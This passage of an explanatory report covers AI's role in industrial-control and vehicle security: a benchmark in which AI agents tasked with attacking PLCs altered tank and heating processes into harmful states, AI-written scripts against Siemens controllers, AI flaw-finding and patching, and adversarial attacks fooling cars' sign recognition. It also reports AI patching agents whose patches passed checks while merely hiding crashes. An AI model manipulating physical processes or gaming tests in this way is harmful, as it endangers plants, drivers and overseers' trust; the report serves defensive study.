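| One tank more than 85% full, a connected one 45% to 60% full | Acts when an upper tank is more than 95% full | 11 of 33 |

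Agents did best with the single tank, where they only had to raise one level, and worst with the connected tanks, where a change to one tank also affected the others. With the two heating processes, most agents caused a disturbance, but many could not maintain the harmful state for 30 seconds.

All four harmful states lay at least partly outside the range in which the protection acted, so agents could sometimes succeed without defeating it. This is a useful warning to engineers who guard only against extreme values, but it also means that success in PLCBench is less serious than it sounds. A tank that is 87% full has not overflowed, and the study did not test whether any of these states would damage equipment. It also included no operators who might have noticed the change and intervened.

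Better information about the process made the agents more dangerous. In another test on the two easier PLCs, the researchers let the agents see more of what was happening inside three of the processes. Among runs that changed a relevant value, the share that kept the process in the harmful state rose from 44% to 64%. The agents were no better at connecting to the PLC, but they could see more clearly what their changes did. For a similar reason, Cary and Cebul recommended in 2020 that plants guard their historians.

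### AI-written scripts for Siemens controllers

In August 2026 five US agencies warned that attackers were using AI to write scripts for breaking into Siemens controllers. NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes attackers who look for internet-accessible controllers with outdated software or weak passwords. Their scripts can read and change a controller's data, and they imitate ordinary monitoring software so that security staff ignore them. The agencies say AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write such tools.

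The agencies believe the attackers are mainly exploring and preparing. The attackers can learn how a plant works by reading data from its controllers, and they can improve their scripts for later use by trying them out. Some have also written data to controllers, possibly as a test or in preparation for sabotage. The advisory lists possible consequences, such as damaged equipment and safety incidents, but does not report that these attackers have caused any.

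The attackers skip the first two of the five stages and use AI for the third and perhaps the fourth. Their scripts target known weaknesses, so the attackers don't need AI to discover new software flaws. The agencies don't explain in the advisory how they know that AI wrote the scripts, or how much longer the attackers would have needed without it.

### The attacks on US water systems

A few weeks earlier, attackers had disrupted water systems across the US. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reports that utilities in at least seven states had come under attack since 27 July. The attackers connected to controllers over the internet and changed their passwords and network addresses, so operators could no longer monitor the equipment and sometimes could not control it. Some utilities had flooding,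 and some lost water pressure, which can let untreated groundwater seep into the pipes. At least one utility found that someone had altered its control programs.

CISA (2026) adds that some utilities had to run their equipment by hand for long periods and some customers had to boil their water. TechRadar reported the scale of the attacks under the headline *CISA says over 100 US water systems were targeted in July 2026*. *Hackers Target Water Systems in at Least Seven States*, from the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, reports that the attackers hit more than 30 community systems in Minnesota alone, but that officials reported no evidence that drinking water had become unsafe.

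Neither the FBI and EPA's alert nor CISA's bulletin mentions AI. The idea that it played a part comes mostly from the advisory on Siemens controllers. Sabin (2026), in *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, connects the two by pointing out that the AI-written script targeted a type of device also central to the water attacks. But that type is the PLC, which almost every plant uses, and the FBI had seen the water attackers target only Rockwell Automation's controllers, not Siemens's. The water attackers may have used AI, but the public evidence doesn't establish that they did.

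The attackers' identity is also uncertain, though press reports suggest an Iranian group. US agencies had blamed Iranian-affiliated attackers for similar intrusions earlier in the year. According to *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), those attackers tampered with controllers' project files and with the data on operators' screens, and in a few cases disrupted operations and caused financial losses. Sabin also cites a report in The Telegraph that Iran-backed hackers forced a British power plant to shut down for four days at about the time the water attacks began. The shutdown did not affect the country's wider power supply.

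### Missing expertise or open doors?

One explanation for the rarity of physical damage is that few attackers know enough engineering. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) supports this with two attacks on targets in Israel. In one, an intruder destroyed a food producer's refrigeration compressors by flooding them with liquid carbon dioxide, evidently knowing that they could not survive it. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The other attack used ZionSiphon, malware meant for water treatment and desalination plants. It deleted itself because of a mistake in its code, and its developers had not finished the part meant to cause damage.

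On this view AI is dangerous because it supplies knowledge that attackers lack. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that attackers used to have to buy a controller or work through its technical manuals before they could attack it. In Monterrey someone who had not been looking for an industrial server learned from a model why one mattered. The comparison between the two Israeli cases is less clear than it looks, though, because ZionSiphon's fatal mistake was a programming error unrelated to water treatment. AI could have helped its developers too, but with the programming rather than with knowledge of the plant.

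The other explanation is that attackers succeed because plants leave their controllers open to anyone. *CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers attacked in July were connected to mobile-network modems with no firewall in between. An attacker can change a controller's password without knowing what the controller operates. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that experts say the 152,000 public water systems in the US often lack defences. If open controllers are the main problem, AI makes little difference to whether an attacker gets in, and a utility can protect itself by closing the connection.

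The July attacks fit the second explanation better, because the attackers caused trouble in many places with very simple changes and the physical effects were limited. The destruction of the compressors fits the first, because an intruder without the same knowledge would probably have done much less damage. It therefore seems that exposure determines which plants an attacker can disrupt, and expertise determines how much damage the attacker can do there.

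AI matters most when someone without expertise finds an industrial controller exposed to the internet. Until recently, most people who found one would not have known what to do with it, which gave its operator some protection. Figures from the network security company Cato Networks, cited by Help Net Security, suggest how large this group may be. Over three months in 2025, Cato counted more than 235,000 automated requests to read data from industrial devices, aimed at 14,426 addresses in 70 countries, but all the attempts to change data came from a single machine.

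In PLCBench, by contrast, 141 of the 142 agents that read data from a controller also changed data on it. The comparison is not quite fair, because the agents were told to attack, while many of the people who scan the internet are only looking. But PLCBench does show that an agent can use access to a controller to cause a physical effect without knowing the plant in advance. The agents started with the same access that anyone has to an exposed controller.

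None of this measures how much AI helps a particular person. To measure that, researchers would have to give the same task to people with and without a model and compare the results, ideally testing both beginners and experienced engineers. PLCBench tested agents working alone, and Frenos tested plans. The claim that AI makes a beginner dangerous therefore rests mostly on the Monterrey case, in which the attacker failed, and on the judgement of the agencies and companies that investigate attacks.

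### What stops these attacks

Most of the official advice would work whether or not the attacker uses AI. CISA tells utilities to take their controllers off the internet, route any remote access through a secure gateway, replace default passwords and accept connections only from known computers. Utilities also have to look for connections they don't know about, because suppliers and contractors sometimes install modems without recording them. The FBI and EPA warn that contractors may set up several customers' networks the same way, so an attacker who gets into one can easily get into the others.

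Some controllers have a physical switch that blocks changes to their program. The FBI and EPA recommend leaving it in the blocking position except during updates. A remote intruder cannot turn the switch, however good their AI is. Operators should check that the program is correct before setting the switch, because it would also protect any changes an attacker had already made. The agencies also advise utilities to practise running their equipment by hand.

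Faster attackers leave less time between a break-in on the office network and an attempt on the plant. Dragos therefore argues that firewalls and passwords are no longer enough and that plants also need to watch their control networks. Dragos sells monitoring, so it has an interest in this conclusion, and the passwords in Monterrey did hold. The advice is still reasonable, because repeated failures are easy to spot if somebody is looking for them. The Monterrey attacker made many login attempts, and in most of the PLCBench runs that failed on one of the harder PLCs, the agent used up all 100 of its actions without reading any data.

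Zhou and colleagues suggest further defences at the last two stages, though they have not tested them. A controller, or a device in front of it, could reject changes that make no sense in the current state of the process, such as an order to fill a tank that is nearly full. Engineers could design protection around dangerous combinations of values, such as a high level with a high temperature, as well as single extremes. Where the consequences would be serious, that protection should not depend on values that an attacker can change through the same connection. A plant can also separate permission to see detailed readings from permission to change anything, so that an intruder who steals one login cannot both alter the process and watch how it responds.

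## When both sides can find software flaws with AI, who gains?

The attackers who targeted US water systems and Siemens controllers used open connections and known weaknesses. AI can also find flaws that nobody knew about, which can help manufacturers repair their products and intruders attack them. Companies that can install a repair within days will probably gain. The owners of plants, vehicles and aircraft, who may need months or years, will probably be worse off for some time, even if their software improves in the end.

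### How an AI system finds and repairs a flaw

Suppose a pump controller receives messages over a network. Each message begins with a number giving its length, and the controller's program copies that many bytes into a space that holds 64. If the number is 200, the program overwrites the memory beyond that space. The program may crash, or an attacker who chooses the extra bytes carefully may take control of it. Programmers call this common flaw a buffer overflow.

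An automated system can deal with it in five steps:

1. Propose a suspect spot. A language model reads the code and picks out places like this one, where the program trusts a number from outside.
2. Test it. The system writes an input that should trigger the flaw, such as a message with a false length, and runs the program on it.
3. Confirm the fault. A checking tool inside the test version of the program reports any use of memory that the program should not touch.
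4. Write a patch. The model traces the fault to its cause and changes the code, for example to reject messages longer than 64 bytes.
5. Check that nothing else broke. The system rebuilds the program, tries the triggering input again and runs the project's own tests.

If the last step fails, the system returns to the fourth step with the error report. The second and third steps make language models much more useful for this work, because a model may suggest many wrong locations, but only a real fault produces a crash.

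An older method, fuzzing, feeds a program millions of randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. It works well on simple inputs but poorly on inputs that must follow a complicated format, because random changes nearly always break the format. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) found in *SoK* that language models can work out the format from the code and write a valid input. Most of the systems they studied combined fuzzing with language models.

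### The AI Cyber Challenge

Those systems competed in the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that they found 54 of the flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%). In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37% and 25%. A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each task cost about $152.

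Many of the planted flaws were fairly easy to find. When Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs under laboratory conditions, it found 34 of the 63. The competing systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed, mostly because they used language models. The winning system scored nearly 80% more than the runner-up, largely because it kept running after its closest rivals had stopped.

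The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, and Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop a crash and still be wrong. For each flaw, Zhang and colleagues gave a triggering input to two simple patch-writing agents, both using a Claude model from early 2025. Two reviewers then examined the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of 53 (38%) from one agent and 26 of 57 (46%) from the other.

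Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and others closed only one of several routes to the flaw. A few changed what the program did. One, for an image library, stopped the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. A similar mistake in a plant's software might make a display drop the last few alarms from a long list, which could be more dangerous than the original flaw.

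Among the full systems, the top two teams' patches were right 84% and 79% of the time, but two other teams' patches were right only 32% and 23% of the time. The more accurate systems tested each patch against several inputs that triggered the flaw, fuzzed the patched program or had a model review its own work. Newer models probably write better patches, but automatic tests still only cover behaviour that somebody thought to test.

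Repairing a flaw can also require knowledge of the equipment. One planted flaw was in the code that Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic, uses to decode messages from industrial cameras. To repair it correctly, an agent had to understand how Wireshark handled certain standard memory addresses in those cameras.

### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was not yet willing to release to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by late May these partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects.

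| Flaws in open-source projects | Number |
|---|---|
| Serious, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real, though not always serious | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Serious flaws reported to the projects | 530 |
| Of these, patched | 75 |

The projects' maintainers had agreed to receive some of the 530 reports unchecked. Independent security firms did most of the checking, so the 91% share of real flaws doesn't rest only on the word of the company that makes the model.

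Patching flaws is now slower than finding them. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they had no time to repair them. The number of patches is low partly because many of the reports were recent and a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that OpenAI has introduced a similar tool, and it also describes cheaper open-source systems that came out of the AI Cyber Challenge. The finalists had used these systems to find 83 flaws in more than 30 projects by March 2026.

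### Flaws in the software of machines

Some of these flaws affect industrial equipment. One was in U-Boot, a program that starts up many embedded devices, the small computers inside other products. Others were in Linux and could have let attackers disable devices common in critical infrastructure. Anthropic found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that computers use to prove their identity. wolfSSL's developers have since repaired it, but manufacturers still have to put the repaired version into their products, and owners have to install the update.

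There is much less evidence about software written specifically for machines. The AI Cyber Challenge prepared tasks on an operating system for small devices (FreeRTOS), network code for such devices (lwIP) and a protocol for vehicle-tracking terminals (jt808). None of these tasks counted towards the score, because the organisers had not supplied the test programs that the systems needed. The contest included no avionics software.

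Medical devices provide the closest example. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security company Trail of Bits, which came second in the contest, has worked with the US health department to find and fix many flaws in these devices. It had to build a new system for this because device software often comes as machine code, which is harder for models to analyse than the source code that programmers write. Plant operators have been slower to accept such help. Theori, the third-placed team, had signed agreements with fewer than five critical infrastructure organisations.

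### Proving that a flaw is absent

Testing can show that a program crashes on a particular input, but it can't show that the program never crashes. Formal verification can, by proving mathematically that the program meets a written specification. Another program, the proof checker, confirms each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that language models suit this work because the checker rejects every invalid proof, so a model that makes a mistake has to try again.

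In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, code that other programs use. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that such work used to take experts years. The researchers took the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which are small programs that feed inputs to a library, and turned each one into a statement that the program exits normally on every allowed input, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude had to prove each statement.

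EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives an input limit of 64 MB, which allows more than 2^500,000,000 different inputs, far too many to test one by one. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude also found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

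The proofs leave out several things that matter in a plant:

- Code that the tests don't reach. A library may have hundreds of functions, and each proof covers only what its test program uses.
- Other processors and surroundings. The proofs apply to code compiled for RISC-V chips and assume that the chip and the operating system behave as the researchers modelled them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes a proof about a whole program on x86, a much more widely used type of processor.
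- Programs that do several things at once. The test programs run one sequence of instructions, but a controller may handle messages while it runs its control logic.
- Correct behaviour. A program that never crashes can still start a pump at the wrong water level.

Claude can sometimes also prove that software behaves correctly. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that a compression routine in Linux follows its published standard. Compression is an easy case because the standard already states exactly what the output should be. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. For a water tank, the specification might be that the water never rises above four metres, but whether that holds depends on the pump, the pipes and the level sensor as well as the software.

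Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* describes a decade of experience with encryption libraries in which the large verified parts stayed free of bugs. Developers and users found bugs only in the unverified code around them.

### Why repairs reach equipment slowly

The operator of an online service can repair a flaw by changing the software on its own servers. A flaw in a controller may affect thousands of devices with different owners, and each owner has to install the patch. Owners may have to wait for certification, in aviation as well as in plants, or for a planned outage, which in some plants comes only once a year or less. Two other problems can make a repair impossible:

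- Missing manufacturers. If the company that made a device has closed or ended support, there may be nobody left with the source code and the authority to issue a patch.
- Fixed software. Some devices cannot accept an update, or have too little memory for a new version.

Cybersecurity Dive reports that operators also run highly customised equipment and often struggle to test patches on it. DARPA's programme manager considers the new systems' ability to check patches especially valuable for these operators. But checking the code alone doesn't show how a machine will respond, so the operator still needs a spare device or a good simulation.

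Rare equipment used to have some protection because few attackers would bother to study it. In *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026), Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security gives the example of a system with only 12 copies in the world. An attacker can now study it with a language model in three minutes for about $3. A defender can also use AI to design protection for those 12 systems, work that would once have cost too much.

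A patch can help attackers. They can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what the manufacturer changed and work out where the flaw was. This puts owners who have to wait to install the patch in greater danger until they do.

### An exposure calculation

The number of days on which an attacker could use a published flaw against a device is:

exposed days = max(0, P − E)

Here P is the day on which the owner installs the patch, and E is the day on which an attacker has a working exploit, a program or input that uses the flaw. Both count from the day the manufacturer publishes the patch. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to write an exploit from 30 days to one:

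| | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant equipment, patched on day 180 | 150 days | 179 days |
| Online service, patched on day 3 | 0 days | 2 days |
| Device that nobody can patch | No end | No end |

By this measure, faster exploits add only 29 days, or 19%, to the plant's exposure, because it was already exposed most of the time. The online service used to be safe but now has to patch within a day. If the plant could install the patch on day 90, its exposure would fall to 89 days, less than before AI.

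But the calculation leaves out the number of people able to attack. Suppose that on each exposed day, every capable group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking into the plant. With N groups and d exposed days, the chance of at least one break-in is:

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^(N × d)

| Capable groups | Exposed days | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 7% |
| 5 | 179 | 9% |
| 50 | 179 | 59% |
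| 50 | 89 | 36% |
| 50 | 2 | 1% |

In this invented example, faster exploits alone raise the plant's risk from 7% to 9%. Ten times as many attackers raise it to 59%, and patching twice as fast then lowers it only to 36%. The online service, which is exposed for two days, has a risk of 1%. Nobody has measured how many more people can attack a plant because of AI, but on these figures the plant's operators should worry more about new attackers than about faster exploits.

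The calculation also assumes that attackers can reach the device. A controller with no outside connection may run for years with a known flaw and never come under attack. If attackers find a flaw before the manufacturer does, the exposure begins before any patch exists. Patching also doesn't protect a utility whose controller accepts changes from anyone on the internet.

### Could defenders gain a lasting advantage?

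A manufacturer has two advantages over an attacker. It has its product's source code, and it can search that code for flaws before release. Anthropic reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. A flaw fixed before release never needs a patch, which is especially valuable for equipment that owners can rarely update.

Proofs could make defenders' advantage permanent. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so each repair leaves attackers with fewer, and a proof can rule out a whole type of flaw. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that if AI can automate proofs, security may no longer depend on racing to patch the next flaw.

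This argument is strong for new equipment, because a manufacturer could prove that a controller's message-handling code has no memory errors before installing it in a plant for 20 years. But it does little for a controller that has been running since 2010. Somebody also has to adopt the verified code, so astrangeattractor's *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* recommends verifying small, widely used programs that have definite plans for adoption.

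The advantage of having the source code may also shrink. Equipment often contains open-source libraries that anyone can read, and models are getting better at working with machine code. The proofs for RISC-V and x86 both dealt with compiled programs.

Learned components don't fit this argument well. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Cary and Cebul's forecast, points out that the weaknesses of a learned defence come from how it works, so engineers can't simply patch them. Adapting the defence to resist one kind of deception may leave it open to another.

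### One flaw is enough

A defender has to repair every serious flaw, whereas an attacker may need only one. If a program has n flaws and the defender finds each with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all is pⁿ. With 20 flaws and the 86% detection rate of the AI Cyber Challenge, that chance is about 5%. To have a 95% chance of finding all 20, the defender would need to find each with probability 99.7%.

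An attacker with the same model as the defender may miss the same flaws, because they are hard to find with that model. A better model may find them. Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws with Mythos Preview as it had found in Firefox 148 with an earlier Claude model. Manufacturers therefore have to search their old products again, including those they no longer sell, whenever a much stronger model appears.

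A single software flaw rarely lets an intruder cause physical damage in a plant, because they must still overcome the control logic and the safety equipment. The argument therefore applies more to data theft than to physical sabotage.

Attackers can also choose the weakest targets, and many utilities are poorly protected. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky, 2026) reports that about 80% of US water systems lack even basic protection and that about 45,000 serve 3,300 people or fewer. A utility that small may have no one who can install a patch, so it gains little when its suppliers use a model to find flaws.

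### The dangerous transition

Defenders may gain in the long run and still lose for years beforehand, if people find flaws faster than they can repair them. The average number of published but unpatched flaws in a plant is:

open flaws = flaws published per year × average wait in years

Suppose a plant installs patches once a year, so that each published flaw goes unpatched for six months on average. If its suppliers publish four flaws a year, the plant has two published but unpatched flaws at a typical moment. If AI helps the suppliers find and publish 40 a year, it has 20. The software is no worse, but attackers who could never have found those flaws can now read about them. To get back to two, the plant would have to install patches within about 18 days on average.

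Anthropic warns of new risks in this interim period, and its count of 75 patches for 530 reported flaws supports the warning. The period could be short for a web browser, which updates itself within days. For industrial equipment it could last until owners replace their oldest devices, which may take decades. Even if defenders eventually gain a lasting advantage, that does little to help someone who runs an old plant now.

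### Early access for defenders

Giving defenders a strong model before attackers have one should help with the transition. In June 2026 Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, most of them providers of critical infrastructure, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing*. TechInformed's *Anthropic's Mythos rollout turns patch speed into a board test* reports that on 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which the company describes as a model of the same class made safe for general use. The original partners therefore had a head start of about two months, and the new ones had a few days at most.

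Safeguards can extend the head start. Fable 5 has restrictions on misuse, and only a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, the same model with some restrictions lifted. But attackers can avoid these restrictions by using a downloadable model. If downloadable models are four to seven months behind, as AISI estimates, models comparable to Mythos Preview should have become available to anyone between August and November 2026.

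The exposure calculation can include a head start of H days:

exposed days = max(0, P − H − E)

Suppose defenders have a 60-day head start, during which attackers can do nothing. The manufacturer publishes a patch on the first day, and attackers need one day after the head start ends to write an exploit. An online service that patches on day 3 is not exposed, but a plant that patches on day 180 is exposed for 119 days. To protect the plant fully, the head start would have to last about six months.

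Early access is therefore most useful to organisations that can already patch quickly, but it can still help plants indirectly. The flaw in wolfSSL would have been more dangerous if attackers had found it first, and manufacturers can use the same tools on products before selling them.

### Project Watershed 250

On 31 August 2026, while at least 12 states were responding to the attacks on water systems, the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a pilot project to help water utilities in Texas. *Trump administration tests cyber and AI tools to secure Texas water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that 13 companies, including Microsoft, Google and Dragos, are providing free security and AI tools for six months. The state's cyber agency runs the project, and the results will influence whether it is extended to other states.

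Besides software, the project offers utilities practical help. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead "Project Watershed 250" cybersecurity pilot* lists security assessments and hands-on help with repairs, and CyberScoop also reports mock attacks to test the utilities' defences. This suits small utilities better than another tool for finding flaws would, because they mostly lack people to act on what they already know. Coker (2026), in *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas to Protect Water Infrastructure*, notes that the project also covers rural providers.

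Scale may be a problem for the project, which would have to help about 285 public water systems a week to reach all of the more than 7,400 in Texas within six months. Kramer and colleagues call the effort well intentioned but argue that it doesn't address the underlying causes, which include a lack of money and staff and the federal government's limited power to require better security. Closing an open connection this winter will keep a utility safer after the pilot ends, but someone will then have to pay for any monitoring that had been free.

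A separate scheme, the Water Watch Center, may last longer. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) describes it as a joint effort of the National Rural Water Association and volunteers from the hacker community. The center pays security companies to watch rural utilities' networks for intruders and advise the utilities on their defences. Monitoring can help even when a device cannot be patched, as long as someone at the utility can respond to an alarm.

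The Texas pilot is due to finish around the end of February 2027. Useful measures of its success would be how many controllers the utilities took off the internet, how many days they needed to install a patch before and during the pilot, and whether any improvements were still in place a year later. The number of flaws found would be a poor measure, because finding flaws is now easier than fixing them.

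## How can a car's vision system be fooled?

A car can misread a road sign even if its software has no bugs and nobody has broken into its computers. The neural network that interprets the camera's images learned from examples, and an attacker beside the road can make it give a wrong answer by altering the scene in front of the camera, without any connection to the car.

A fooled vision system can display the wrong speed limit on the dashboard, make the car brake or steer wrongly, and at worst cause a crash. Many experiments measure only the network's output or the symbol on the dashboard, so an attack success rate of 90% doesn't mean that 90% of cars would crash.

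### How small changes add up

To create an adversarial example, an attacker looks for the change to an input that increases the model's error most within a set budget. Yan and Yin (2025), in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*, describe this search as an optimisation problem, which in simplified form is:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original image, y is the correct answer, f is the model, L is its error, δ is the change and ε is the budget. Researchers often measure the change by the largest difference in any single pixel. With a budget of 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel may change by more than 0.01, which a person would hardly notice.

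A simple linear model shows why such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, adds up the results and reports a stop sign if the total is above zero. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.001, but together they lower it by:

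10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10

An image that scored 6 would drop to −4, and the model would no longer detect a stop sign. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by only about 0.1. A model can therefore work well despite ordinary camera noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

Neural networks often respond almost linearly to small changes in their input. An attacker who has a copy of the network can calculate how each pixel affects its error. An attacker without a copy can prepare the attack on a similar public network and hope that it also works on the target.

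### From a digital image to a real sign

On a real road, the attacker can't set each pixel separately. The camera sees the sign from changing distances and angles and in different light, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The attack usually also has to work in many frames, because the camera takes many pictures a second as the car approaches the sign. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, explain that physical attacks therefore typically need much larger changes than digital ones, which makes them easier for people to notice.

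Researchers drew wide attention to digital adversarial examples in 2013. In 2018 Kevin Eykholt and colleagues misled a recognition system with black-and-white stickers on real traffic signs, including stop signs. Later attacks imitated graffiti or used shadows and projected light. Ji and colleagues report success rates of up to 90% for their attack, but they tested it on research models, not on cars that people can buy.

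### Making the model harder to fool

Adversarial training prepares a model for these attacks by including them in its training:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

The inner part searches for the change to the image that increases the error most. The outer part then adjusts the model's internal numbers, θ, to reduce the error on the changed image. Training repeats both steps over many images.

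The model becomes more resistant to the kind and size of change it was trained on, but not necessarily to others, such as a sticker that changes a few pixels a lot instead of all of them slightly. *Off the Rails* (2026) shows a similar gap with a related method, which trains on varied copies of each image. The study tested attacks on planners, the networks that choose a car's path, using recorded drives. Of the planners tested, the one trained this way resisted a simulated physical patch best, losing 10.2% of its driving score, but it remained highly vulnerable to digital attacks.

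Other methods give a mathematical guarantee. In randomised smoothing, a program adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Yan and Yin give the size of change that cannot alter this answer:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p_A is the probability of the most common answer, p_B is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The formula measures the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 90% and p_B is 10%, then R is about 0.64.

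This radius is small compared with the attacks above. The 10,000 changes of 0.01 in the linear example have a combined size of 1, so the certificate would not cover them. A sticker on a sign that changes 400 pixels by 0.5 has a combined size of 10, and the certificate, though correct, rules out only much weaker attacks.

### Tests on production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks meant to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four recent cars from leading brands. The researchers did not have the cars' software, so they prepared each attack on two public models. They tested 30 combinations of attack, model, car and sign, and drove past each altered sign three times.

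Only two of the 30 combinations worked, a success rate of 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred from one model to another. Both successes involved the same car's recognition of stop signs and worked in all three drives, but that car recognised every altered speed limit sign.

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory once they have detected it. They showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the place where it had been. The three cars still responded as if the sign were there.

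This memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to invent one. Suppose a car has n independent chances to detect a sign, and the attack works each time with probability p. To hide a real sign, the attack must work every time. To create a false one, it has to work only once:

chance of hiding a sign = pⁿ

chance of creating a sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten chances and an attack that works 90% of the time, the attacker hides a real sign in only 35% of drives but almost always creates a false one. Even if the attack worked only half the time, it would create a false sign in 99.9% of drives. The chances are not independent, since an attack that works at 20 metres will probably also work at 19, but creating a false sign is still easier than hiding a real one.

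Memory doesn't fully explain the low success rate, though, because the only car the attacks fooled had it and the one car without it resisted every attack. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software may have mattered more. The test speed of 5 mph also made hiding harder, because a car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph.

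Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite kind of attack in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, DiffSign, uses an image generator to produce posters that look like street art or logos to people but like traffic signs to a recognition system. Two production cars each drove past the posters ten times per scenario while an observer in the back seat watched the car's display. A false sign appeared on the display in 97% of the drives.

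| | Wang and colleagues | Ma and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Hide a real sign | Create a false sign |
| Production cars | 4 | 2 |
| Signs | Stop, 25 mph limit | 5 km/h limit, children crossing |
| Drives | 3 per combination | 10 per scenario |
| Weather | Sunny afternoons | Sunny afternoon |
| Result | 2 of 30 combinations worked | 97% of drives |

The two results are compatible because a car's memory hinders the attacker in one case and helps in the other. Ma and colleagues moved the car away after each drive to clear its memory, so an old detection could not count as a new success. However, they measured their success rate on only two cars, in good light. In separate tests with a camera and a research model, the false stop sign worked in 85% of frames in sunshine but only 48% at night.

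A car could require a sign to appear in several frames before accepting it. If it required five frames out of ten, an attack that worked in 10% of frames would create a false sign in 0.2% of drives, compared with 65% if one frame were enough. But DiffSign worked in 83% of frames on average across the camera tests, and an attack that strong would still succeed almost every time. The stricter rule would also make it easier to hide a real sign.

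Three programs that look for suspicious patches, tested by Ma and colleagues, did not solve the problem either. The strongest reduced the attack's success rate to 44%, but left the recognition system able to detect only 4% of genuine signs. With the least disruptive, the system still detected 97% of genuine signs, but the attack worked 83% of the time.

A digital map may help more, provided the car can determine its location. If the map gives a limit of 120 km/h for a motorway, a sign for 5 km/h is suspect. But the car can't ignore every sign that is missing from the map, because road workers put up temporary limits.

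### From a wrong symbol to a wrong manoeuvre

In many cars, sign recognition only informs the driver, who can see that a limit of 5 km/h makes no sense on a motorway. The risk is greater if the car adjusts its speed automatically. Ma and colleagues tested this only in a simulator, where their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. Earlier attacks never made the car stop, mainly because it recognised the false signs too late to react.

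A driving system also contains parts that can correct the network's mistakes. In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving programs in a simulator, using patterns designed with full knowledge of the programs' networks. The patterns made all three programs stop the car when it should have kept going. Attempts to steer the car out of its lane failed at first, even though the network chose the wrong direction.

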